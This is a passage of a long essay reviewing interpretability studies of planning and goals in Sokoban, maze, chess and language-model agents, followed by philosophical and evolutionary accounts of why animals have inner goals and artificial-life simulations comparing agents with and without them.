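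### How the network makes its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of this type and found a simpler way to read its plans. The network's memory consists of channels, each with one unit for every square of the grid. Many channels stand for a single direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the network's other 37 channels.

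Changing the path channels also controlled the network better than changing the patterns that probes had found. It changed the player's own move in 53.2 percent of attempts, compared with 20.7 percent when the probe patterns were used. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well and still mislead researchers about where the plan is.

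The weights between the channels show how the network makes the plan. Some weights start short paths next to boxes and targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with a bias towards continuing straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps so that another route can replace them. When two directions are active at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

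This is quite close to Minsky's account if that account can include planning. The network has a description of where the boxes should go and a process that removes the differences between that description and where they are. Like the General Problem Solver, it also works backwards from the target, although it has no list of differences ranked by difficulty. The comparison is more convincing because nobody designed the network to work this way. The finding doesn't show that every system with a goal would learn a similar process, since Guez and colleagues chose a design with memory and repeated computation, which suits planning.

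### Changing a plan and changing a goal

When the interventions on the player's and the box's routes succeeded, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the goal hadn't changed. The interventions show that the network has an explicit plan, but they don't show whether it also has an explicit goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Sokoban network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues used in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They argue that activity in the path channels works like a score for each possible move, with targets raising the score and obstacles lowering it. Unlike the training reward, which took away 0.1 for every step, the scores don't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually chooses short routes only because a short path is the first to join a box to a target, and the researchers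 used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

The network clearly reasons about how to get boxes onto targets, but the scores apply to moves in one particular puzzle, so they represent the plan more than the goal. The weights make the network start paths at target squares rather than at some other kind of square. The preference for short routes is even more clearly implicit, because it comes from the timing of the whole process and no score represents it.

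Altering the activity that marks where the targets are might change the goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already done something similar in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, with a network that looks for cheese in a maze. They identified 11 channels that track the cheese and edited them to point to a different square. The network's normalised probability of following the path to that square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

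The researchers' edit may have changed where the network registered the cheese without changing its goal of reaching cheese. Similarly, if someone tells a woman that her train leaves from platform 4 when it leaves from platform 9, she will go to platform 4, but her goal is still to catch the train. To change the network's goal, an experimenter would have to make it go to something else while it still registered the cheese in the right place.

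### Chess and plans that the network doesn't follow

Much of this work follows a study of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and asked whether the network alone looked ahead. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they considered the first three moves of the best line of play: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

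They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would end, the odds of the correct first move fell by as much as they would if its probability dropped from 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the activity for most other squares had far less effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, though this depended heavily on the position.

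A network doesn't always follow a plan it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but the final layer chose a different one, even though the usual signs of look-ahead were still present. The network also has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of these puzzles that output rated the correct move above the one the network chose.

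The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to choose a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they shifted the activity near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training data doesn't seem to have favoured the wrong moves. The researchers gave these puzzles to the search that had produced the data, and it put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move. Their explanation is that safe play is usually sensible, so the network learned it and then applied it in rare positions where it is a mistake.

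This resembles the overtrained rats, which seemed to keep their knowledge of what pressing achieved without using it. The network's tendency to play safe is also like the tendency to bring the queen out early in Dennett's example, since nobody programmed either one and both affect which moves get played. An engineer who found only the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the network would make wrong predictions in the positions where the look-ahead conflicts with the tendency to play safe.

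### A language model in a grid

A language model's goal is often stated in its prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a grid map drawn in text symbols and prompted it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes. They always showed the model the whole map, because even a stronger model had walked into known dead ends when parts of it were hidden. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or wasn't pursuing the goal.

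The model got worse as the task got harder. In the test grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal at the smallest size and 78.7 percent at the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is modest plasticity, since the model could reach the goal from different places but how well it did so depended on the obstacles.

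The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. However, it picked up the key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key present and 75.5 percent without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that four-point gap could easily be chance.

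Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. That is plausible, but the behavior could also come from the prompt itself, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening the door. A model that over-applied this instruction would behave the same way even without associations from games. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the key an unfamiliar name, or by leaving out the instructions about it when there is no door.

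### What the probes found in the language model

The other half of the study used a probe to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activity just before it started reasoning. The probe was about 70 percent accurate. It placed the model's position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations on average, even in the largest grids, but was poor at locating walls. A linear probe like those used on the Sokoban network managed only 39.1 percent on grids where the more complex probe reached 75.7 percent, so the information wasn't in a simple form.

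Arghal and colleagues treat the predicted map as the model's beliefs about the grid and ask whether its mistakes make sense given those beliefs. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the predicted one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is a useful way to judge behaviour, because someone walking in the wrong direction may still be trying to get to the station. But there are only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some of these matches must be coincidences. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the predicted one, which suggests that the probe missed part of what guided them.

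The evidence for long plans is weaker. A probe that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent after. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read from the model but the map harder to read, since the accuracy of the predicted maps fell from about 75 to 60 percent.

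The interventions mostly failed. The researchers ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, but replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is not very different from showing it another grid. The probes therefore found information about the goal's location, but did not find a state that controls the model's behaviour the way the plans in the Sokoban network do.

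The prompted goal is easy to change, since anyone can write a different letter in the instructions. In this respect the model is like Chapman's Blockhead, whose goal is in the stack of blocks in front of it. An explicit goal in the prompt isn't evidence of a goal in the weights. If the model's tendency to go for the key comes from training, it would be evidence that training left something beyond the prompted goal, but that could be anything from a separate goal to a habit of mentioning keys and then walking towards them.

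### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They criticise, among others, the behavioural measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which scores a system by how well we can predict its actions by assuming that it maximises some utility function. Any behaviour maximises some trivial utility function, so the measure can use only functions that depend on the situation and not on the system's actions.

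Rajcic and Søgaard reply with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does brings it closer to cheese, so its score is zero whether it searches carefully or wanders about. Similarly, behaviour alone couldn't tell us what Scheffler's cat was waiting for at the empty mousehole. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. The mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to choose between such descriptions. The calculations also soon become unmanageable when there are other agents, because what one mouse should do can depend on what it expects another mouse to do.

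One group of researchers argues that looking inside a network doesn't help identify its goal, because doing so assumes there is a goal inside to find. Different systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To support their argument, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort points into groups. Each network learned one of two sorting tasks, and the researchers then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

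This experiment shows much less than they claim. Every network had learned its task, so its weights determined which task it performed, and anyone could identify that task by giving the network some points to sort. Comparing raw weights across hundreds of networks is a poor method because different sets of weights can do the same job. The Sokoban researchers instead looked at activity in one network at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kind of planning machinery in four other networks that they had trained separately, so different networks sometimes solve a problem in similar ways.

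The objection that researchers assume what they set out to show has some force against probes, because researchers choose in advance what a probe will look for. It has much less force against interventions, because the predictions can turn out wrong. Bush and colleagues took that risk when they predicted which route the network would take after they altered its activity. The 456 failures with the language model show that such experiments don't always give the result the researcher expects. A successful intervention shows that the altered state affects the behaviour, whether or not anyone calls that state a plan.

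Interventions don't completely answer how specific a network's goal is. If editing some channels sends a network to a different square, those channels might represent cheese or just something yellow. A researcher can test this by putting a yellow block in the maze and seeing whether the network goes to it. Two descriptions of a goal usually predict different behaviour in some situation. If they never do, it isn't obvious that there is a fact about which one is correct.

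Arghal and colleagues come closest to a published reply. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard on the weaknesses of behavioural tests, but take these as a reason to look inside the model as well. Judging the model's moves against its own picture of the grid is a partial answer, since a mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese around the corner can then count as looking for it. They don't answer the question about specificity, and they already knew the goal because they had written it in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch how behaviour develops in simulations with several agents, though they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. A simulation might reveal a goal that nobody had written down, but it wouldn't show whether the agent held that goal in an inner state.

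## Why natural selection would produce inner goals rather than fixed reactions

Minsky describes how someone who keeps failing to solve a problem may start to wonder why she should have any goals at all. His one-sentence answer, which he considers obvious, is that she has no choice. We have goals because our brains evolved that way, and people without goals became extinct "because they simply could not compete".

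There is no evidence that people without goals ever existed. A rat works less for a food that has made it ill, so it has an inner state that represents that food. The last common ancestor of rats and people lived tens of millions of years before the first humans. If both species inherited this ability from that ancestor, people with goals never competed with people without them.

Whether the claim is true also depends on what "goal" means. In the broad sense, it is true of plants as well as people, since a living thing that didn't tend to reach food, light or whatever else it needs would die out. If a goal has to be an inner state, the claim is false as a general rule, because plants and many simple animals do very well with fixed reactions. Armin Schulz, the philosopher who argues that a few rules can replace many reflexes, gives the example of ants that clean their nest. According to the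 University of Kansas' *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (2018), these ants carry anything that smells of oleic acid to the refuse pile, whether it is dead or alive. Dead ants give off this acid, so the reaction keeps the nest clean without any ant needing to have a clean nest as its goal.

Maintaining an inner goal takes energy, and consulting it takes time. To improve on Minsky's answer, one would have to explain when an inner goal is worth that energy and time.

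### Detection systems and drives

The philosopher Kim Sterelny attempted such an answer in his book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains the account in detail before criticising it. Sterelny starts with what he calls a detection system, in which a single cue triggers a single response. For example, when hair cells on a cockroach's head register a gust of air, the cockroach runs away. A striking toad moves the air, so this response often saves the cockroach.

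Detection systems need few resources, but other animals can exploit them. A male firefly that flies towards the flashes of its own species may find a predator imitating them. Some beetles live in ants' nests by copying the ants' chemical signals and the gestures with which ants beg for food. Even without deception, the same cue may accompany things that call for different responses. Sterelny calls an environment transparent if simple cues reliably indicate what matters, and predicts that detection systems will work well there. In other environments, selection may favour something more elaborate, provided that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages and suitable variants arise.

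An animal can improve on a detection system by combining cues. Reed warblers, which have to tell their own eggs from very similar cuckoo eggs, respond to an egg's size, colour and shape, to when it appeared, and to whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal can also respond to the same discovery in several ways. If it notices a predator, it might flee, approach, or carry on feeding but stay alert. An animal that both combines cues and has several possible responses has an inner state that tracks something in the world without being tied to any one action. Sterelny calls this a decoupled representation and considers it belief-like.

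Sterelny argues that desires did not evolve for the same reasons, although an animal with several possible responses needs some way to choose among them. A cuckoo benefits from deceiving a warbler, but false signals from an animal's stomach to its brain would benefit neither, because both depend on the same animal's survival and reproduction. Selection should therefore make the body's signals of its own needs clear and reliable. Drives such as hunger and thirst, which signal that the body has departed from its normal state, can then control behaviour directly. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could just feel thirsty. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on, much as avoiding obstacles overrode going through doors in Maes's patrolling robot.

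Sterelny uses the word "preference" only for a representation of some state of the outside world that an animal can plan to bring about. He thinks preferences help when an animal has many possible actions or has needs its ancestors never had. An animal can also learn new preferences and act on them without an immediate feeling of reward. But he attributes preferences with confidence only to humans and our close extinct relatives, and he thinks even people do much of what they do without them.

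This challenges Minsky less than it seems to, because a drive that signals a departure from a set point works like Minsky's low-level difference-engines, such as the one that regulates body temperature. Sterelny doubts that most animals have inner states that specify results outside their bodies, such as reaching a particular waterhole. His account therefore allows many animals to have simple explicit goals.

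### Reading the body and choosing what to do

Spurrett accepts most of what Sterelny says about beliefs but rejects his contrast between beliefs and desires. One of his objections is that an animal can have trouble reading its own needs even if nothing is trying to deceive it. For example, artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, and they are spread unevenly. A person's nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one and the cheeks have about four, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. A brain has to combine such signals to tell whether the body as a whole is too cold, just as a warbler has to combine cues about an egg.

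*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives a further reason for doubt, which is that the parts of a body don't always have the same interests. Different genes in one animal can benefit from different behaviour, and most large animals have other organisms living inside them. In an extreme case, a liver fluke living inside an ant makes it climb a blade of grass.

These are real limits, but they only show that drives need good information. An animal could combine dozens of signals into an accurate measure of thirst and still have only a drive. Spurrett's other objection is stronger because it applies even to an animal that knows its needs perfectly. The animal still has to choose how and when to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Eating reduces thirst as well as hunger, because food usually contains water. Each option takes different amounts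 of energy and time and carries different dangers, and these change from hour to hour. An animal that knows exactly how thirsty it is may still not know whether to drink now at a waterhole with a lion nearby, where the danger is much more serious than being a little hungry every day.

A fixed ranking of drives deals badly with such choices. If thirst always outranked hunger, a slightly thirsty animal would leave a large carcass to scavengers for a few sips from a stream that will still be there in the evening. If hunger always outranked thirst, it would make the opposite mistake. With any strict ranking, the smallest amount of one good counts for more than the largest amount of another, so the animal can't trade them off.

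Spurrett proposes that preferences solve this problem. He means something simpler by "preference" than Sterelny does: an inner state that attaches a value to an available action, given the animal's needs and surroundings. Actions that lead to water should rise in value when the animal is short of water, and defensive actions should rise in value when it notices a predator. The values have to be on a common scale so that the animal can compare, for example, a drink with an hour's rest. Spurrett suggests utility as the scale, a more abstract quantity than calories, because calories are not always what the animal most lacks.

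In an experiment by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, rats chose between a sugar solution and rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. They traded one off against the other and responded sensibly when one option combined the two. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice requires the brain to represent all competing rewards on one scale. Spurrett claims only that such a scale is one way to choose efficiently. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher found more direct evidence in monkeys that earned juice by looking at one target or another. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, the activity of neurons linked to each movement varied with how much juice the monkeys could expect from it.

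Sterelny could reply that a ranking need not be so crude, since a strong hunger might override a weak thirst. Spurrett anticipates this and says that if drives represent how strongly the animal needs something and compete on that basis, they do much of what he thinks preferences should do, so the disagreement is partly about words. He also accepts that animals save effort by switching between broad modes such as feeding and fleeing. But a herring gull still prefers some eggs to others while brooding, and an animal in any mode has to decide when to leave that mode. Very hungry animals, for instance, often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

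### Whether preferences could have come before beliefs

Most philosophers who write about the evolution of the mind give more space to beliefs than to desires. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences could have evolved first. His main evidence is a family of computer programs that learn which actions are worth taking without learning what those actions do. Programs of this kind are called model-free. In a simple version, the program stores a value for each action in each situation, and after each attempt it corrects the value:

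new value = old value + *a* × (reward received − old value),

where *a* sets how fast it learns. If the program expects a reward of 4, receives 6 and has *a* set to 0.5, the value rises to 5. Fuller versions also take account of how promising the next situation is, so that an action can gain value by leading towards a later reward. The program always has a ranking of its options, but it has no model that predicts what will happen next.

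Spurrett calls this "a kind of existence proof" that preferences can be useful without beliefs. He admits that programmers often give such programs help that no animal gets. A chess program, for example, doesn't have to work out from an image which piece is a bishop. These programs also usually have no body, so he adds an argument about bodies. An animal with a separate body part for every activity would be absurdly large and would rarely use many of its parts. Real animals use the same limbs for many things, so they often have to give up one action to perform another. A dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time. Nervous systems therefore need points at which one use of a muscle is selected over others, and those are convenient places for values to have an effect.

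Animals can avoid some harmful actions without using values. Sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other slugs and their eggs. But while a slug is laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. It needs neither a belief about its offspring nor a low value for eating them.

Spurrett argues that detecting something is not the same as believing it, so a program can respond differently in different situations without having beliefs about which situation it is in. The cockroach detects moving air, but it can't use that information for anything else or when the air is still. The distinction is fair, because if every detection counted as a belief, an account of beliefs would have nothing left to explain. Spurrett concludes only that preferences could have come first, not that they did.

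It is less clear that Spurrett has explained the origin of goals. A model-free program stores a value for pressing the lever, but that value doesn't specify food. If the food became disgusting, the program would at first keep pressing, like a rat with a habit. An animal could therefore have a complete set of Spurrett's preferences with only fixed reactions learned from rewards, without representing any result it was working towards.

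### Replacing a table with a rule

Schulz thinks that Sterelny never makes it clear what animals gain by having desires instead of drives. In *The benefits of rule following* (2013), he says that an animal with desires consults an explicit rule about what it ought to do, whereas one with drives reacts by reflex. An animal that consults a rule doesn't have to memorise as many links between situations and actions. In *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz adds that an animal could have desires without beliefs, applying an explicit rule directly to what it perceives, or beliefs without desires, reacting by reflex to what it believes about the world.

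Beliefs save effort by grouping different perceptions together. Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, discusses an ape deciding whether to join a coalition. The offer might come as a hand gesture or an eye movement, from five high-ranking apes or seven lower-ranking ones. An ape with only reflexes would need a separate link to joining for each way of perceiving each good offer. An ape that could first form the belief that it had received a good offer would need only one link, from that belief to joining. The saving from desires comes instead from patterns in how the animal responds, according to an abstract of *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*.

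Suppose an animal comes across food containing between 1 and 10 units of energy, at distances of 1 to 10 metres, and uses 1 unit for every metre it travels. Going for the food is worthwhile if it contains more energy than the trip uses, which is true in 45 of the 100 combinations of food and distance. An animal with only reflexes needs the right reaction to each combination, whereas an animal with a desire could store one rule, "go if the food contains more energy than the trip uses", and work out the answer each time.

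Then it snows, and each metre takes 2 units. Only 20 of the combinations are now worth the trip, so the animal with reflexes has to change 25 reactions from going to staying. If it changes each one only after a bad experience, it will make at least 25 wasted trips. The animal with the rule has to change only one number. Schulz claims that such an animal can adjust more easily when its surroundings change and makes better use of its brain. However, its decisions are slower and take more attention and concentration.

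The same reasoning shows when natural selection should favor reflexes. A cockroach under attack has one useful cue, one useful response and no time to calculate. A rule is also of little use if the surroundings never change, because the animal can keep the same reactions for life. And if the right responses follow no pattern, as when a berry's look doesn't indicate whether it is poisonous, a rule would have to list every berry and would be as long as the table of reactions. Schulz expects desires to evolve where the right action depends on many perceptions but is easy to compute, and where it often changes. He thinks social life among apes meets these conditions, as do some problems about space and causes.

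Schulz thinks representations evolved mainly because they let animals do the same things more efficiently, not, as Sterelny thinks, because they let animals do new things. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked him whether some decisions would be impossible without representations. He granted that some are hard to make by reflex. For example, an animal that knows one event causes two others can immediately see how to bring about either of them. But he thinks an animal with sophisticated enough reflexes could learn to do much the same.

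A review of Schulz's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether he correctly compares the demands of reflexes and representations. In one of his examples, an animal with reflexes has 16 dispositions "to store and consider", and representations reduce the number to eight. But each reflex is a connection triggered by the right stimulus, so the animal doesn't have to search through its dispositions, and an idle reflex takes up no attention. The connections do use energy, but the review finds no common measure for comparing that energy with the effort of thinking. An animal's body can also make some calculations unnecessary. The placement of a female cricket's hearing organs lets her find a singing male without calculating where he is.

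This objection weakens the claim that rules save mental effort, but not the claim that they are easier to change. In the snow example, the animal with reflexes loses energy on wasted trips whether or not it "considers" its reactions. The argument from ease of change is therefore the stronger part of Schulz's account.

Schulz also defines desire very broadly. The rule "go if the food is worth more than the trip" refers to a result, a gain in energy. But the animal could behave the same way by following the rule "go if the size of the food exceeds the distance", which specifies an action but not its purpose. Both rules bring the same saving, and Schulz would count both as desires, but only the first contains a goal in the sense of a result to aim at.

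### Utility functions and unfamiliar odds

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson asks why selection would produce individuals who value outcomes rather than ones with the best behaviour already built in. He answers that an individual can learn things about its own surroundings that no process acting on its ancestors could have built into it.

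In his model, an individual chooses between options that lead to various outcomes, such as different amounts of food. How each outcome affects the number of offspring stays much the same over the generations, so selection can shape how much individuals value it. The odds of getting each outcome from a particular option are local and may be new. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that an option leads to outcome *x*, and *u*(*x*) is the value of that outcome, the option's expected value is

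the sum of *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*) over all outcomes *x*.

Selection supplies *u*, and the individual learns about *p*. The best *u* for selection to supply matches the expected number of offspring, because an individual that maximises this *u* also maximises that number.

Suppose that, for an animal, a day without food has a value of 0, a day with one meal 3 and a day with two meals 4. The second meal adds less because the animal needs it less. A marsh provides one meal every day, so its expected value is 3. A forest provides two meals on half of all days and nothing on the rest, so its expected value is 2. Both places provide one meal a day on average, but the animal should go to the marsh. In a good year, the forest might provide two meals on nine days out of ten, which raises its expected value to 3.6, so the animal should go there instead. A fixed preference for the marsh would be wrong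 that year, but the values of the meals would still be right.

If there were only a few sets of odds and they kept recurring, selection could build in a separate reaction to each, but not to the odds in a forest that none of the animal's ancestors ever saw. Robson's argument explains why inner values would be useful even to an animal with a simple life, as long as the odds vary and the animal has a chance to learn them.

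But such an animal could work in two ways. It could keep a running average of how good each place has turned out to be, as Spurrett's model-free programs do, or it could separately remember how often each place provides meals and how much a meal is worth. Both animals would move to the forest in the good year, but they would respond differently if the worth of a meal suddenly changed. Suppose the animal is less hungry than usual, so that two meals are worth no more than one. The forest's value drops to 2.7, below the marsh's 3. The animal that keeps the two kinds of information apart can switch to the marsh at once, while the other has to visit the forest several more times before its average falls far enough.

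Robson's argument on its own therefore supports inner values that guide learning, but not necessarily an explicit goal that guides each choice. The case for an explicit goal is stronger when an animal's needs change faster than it can learn from new experience. Hunger and thirst change several times a day in most animals, so this can't be rare.

### Why the goals are not fitness itself

Animals and people value many things besides offspring, which is puzzling if the best values are those that match how many they have. People want food, sex, warmth and the respect of others, often even when these will do nothing for their descendants. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels offered an explanation in *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006). If individuals understood perfectly how their actions affect their descendants, selection would do best to give them descendants as their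 only goal, and they would eat only as a means to it. But individuals understand these effects poorly, so they make better choices if they value food and sex directly.

The effects would be hard to learn. Suppose, for example, that eating a certain berry while pregnant raises a child's chance of surviving from 50 to 55 percent. To have a good chance of noticing this, a woman would have to compare about 1,560 children born after she ate the berries with as many born after she did not, which is far more children than anyone has. But if some women inherited a taste for the berries, their families would have 10 percent more surviving children in each generation. After 50 generations, their descendants would be about 117 times as numerous, relative to the others, as at the start. Selection can favour a taste through its effects on far more births than any individual could observe.

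Food and sex therefore stand in for fitness, just as light stands in for whatever benefit plankton get from moving up and down. A stand-in is useful only while it is correlated with what it stands in for. Sweetness was a good sign of energy before artificial sweeteners, and sex led to children more reliably before contraception. Someone who uses either isn't mistaken about her goals, because her goals are sweetness and sex themselves, not the fitness they were linked to in the past.

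Samuelson and Swinkels also used their model to explain why an option that a person doesn't choose can change how much she values the others. A cake on the table, for instance, makes a salad harder to enjoy. If people misjudge their options in predictable ways when something tempting is in sight, selection might favour values that partly offset the error by shifting in those situations. The explanation is ingenious, but in a model like this almost any odd taste could be the best correction for some error, so it needs independent evidence that people make the error.

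In *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz also considers how general a goal should be. He contrasts an animal that follows one general rule, to further its own interests, with an animal that also has a special rule for helping certain others. The first would have to work out in each case whether helping would further its interests, while the second can help without working anything out, which Schulz counts as real altruism. He regards the choice between special and general rules as a version of the choice between reflexes and representations. This fits well with Samuelson and Swinkels, since "seek sweet food" is closer to a reflex than "leave as many descendants as possible" and requires much less calculation.

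### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts are often about different things, and several of them could be true together.

| Account | What the inner goal is | When it pays for itself | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterelny | A represented state of the world that an animal can plan to reach | There are many possible actions, or needs are new | Animals with few and stable needs often act on represented outcomes |
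| Spurrett | A value for each available action in the present situation | One body has many uses, and costs and benefits vary | Animals with versatile bodies choose by a strict ranking of drives |
| Schulz | An explicit rule about what to do | The right responses follow a simple pattern that often changes | Explicit rules are no more common where responses follow a pattern |
| Robson | A value for each outcome, whatever the odds of getting it | Outcomes keep their worth while the odds change | Animals in variable places don't adjust when the odds change |
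| Samuelson and Swinkels | Values for food, sex and other stand-ins for fitness | Individuals can't learn how their actions affect their descendants | Tastes follow fitness even in conditions that no ancestor met |

Spurrett says that Sterelny seems to accept Dickinson's distinction between habits and actions that depend on the value of their outcome. If so, the outcome devaluation experiments, in which rats stopped working for a spoiled reward, are a problem for Sterelny, because they show that preferences, or something close to them, exist in animals only distantly related to us. He could reply that he meant planning, which the rats don't do. But Spurrett argues that this would set the standard for desire too high, since people can want something very much without having any plan for getting it.

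Devaluation also distinguishes preferences that are only values for actions from values for outcomes. Moderately trained rats pass the test, which a model-free program can't do, but overtrained rats often fail it. A complete account has to explain both results.

Spurrett's account fits best with the range of species that learn from rewards, which includes bees, flies, cockroaches, crabs, and octopuses or their relatives. Such learning requires some inner measure of how good a result was, so if he is right, simple values are far more widespread than planning. The cockroach shows that one animal can have a fixed escape reaction and still learn from rewards.

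Testing Schulz's account requires a different experiment. In the snow example, an experimenter could make travel harder, let the animal experience only a few combinations of food and distance, and then test it on combinations it had not met since the change. An animal with a rule should give up all the trips that are no longer worthwhile, while an animal with a table should give up only those it has tried and perhaps a few that closely resemble them. If many species passed this test, and passed it more often when their natural surroundings were changeable, that would be good evidence for Schulz's account. It would still not show whether their rule used energy or only size and distance. To find out, the experimenter could offer large food that the animal had learned was low in energy and see whether it still made the trip.

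## Whether agents with goals outcompete agents without them

Minsky claimed that people without goals became extinct because they could not compete. Nobody can rerun human evolution to check this, but if the general idea is right, agents with inner goals should leave more descendants than agents without them when both live on the same food. Researchers have come close to testing this prediction in simulations and, with a looser sense of "goal", in bacteria.

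A fair test compares agents that differ only in the goal mechanism. If a program that plans its way to food beats one that moves at random, its goal may have contributed little to the result, because the planner also has working sensors, a memory and a model of its surroundings. The goal mechanism should also use time or other resources, since Schulz's argument is about whether the resources saved by following a rule outweigh slower decisions. The test needs more than one environment, because fixed reactions should win in some and lose in others.

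A strict test of competition would also put the rival populations in the same world. A population that lasts a long time on its own might still lose to one that eats faster, even if the faster eaters would eventually have starved.

### Populations with inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated agents that look for food and avoid predators on a grid. Each agent has two neural networks. An action network chooses its next move, and an evaluation network scores how good its current situation is. A learning rule makes the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations if the score has risen since the last step, and less likely if it has fallen.

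The evaluation network stays the same throughout an agent's life. Agents inherit it, with mutations, so a preference for being near food, for example, can pass from one generation to the next. They also inherit the starting weights of the action network, which change as the agents learn. Agents reproduce when they have stored enough energy, and die if they run out of it or a predator catches them, without anyone scoring them.

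Mitchell and Forrest (1993) write in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that populations which both evolved and learned survived longest on average. Populations that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved were far behind.

The last group comes closest to Minsky's people without goals, because those agents inherited reactions and had no use for an evaluation of the results. Their poor performance fits his claim. The second-place result is harder to reconcile with it. Agents that learned without evolving couldn't inherit evaluations that had served their ancestors well, so their goals were presumably arbitrary, yet they did almost as well as agents whose goals selection had shaped.

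Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping any trial still running after 2,000 steps.

| Design | Average survival of the population (steps) | Trials still going at the end |
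|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

The three designs that Mitchell and Forrest describe finished in the same order as before. Adding evolution to learning gained 61 steps (about 6 percent), too large a gain to be chance over so many trials. But agents that evolved without learning did worse than ones that wandered at random. Selection probably had too little time to improve them, since some effects in the original study came from runs of more than three million steps. The rebuilt version is therefore a better test of how new populations survive than of how goals evolve.

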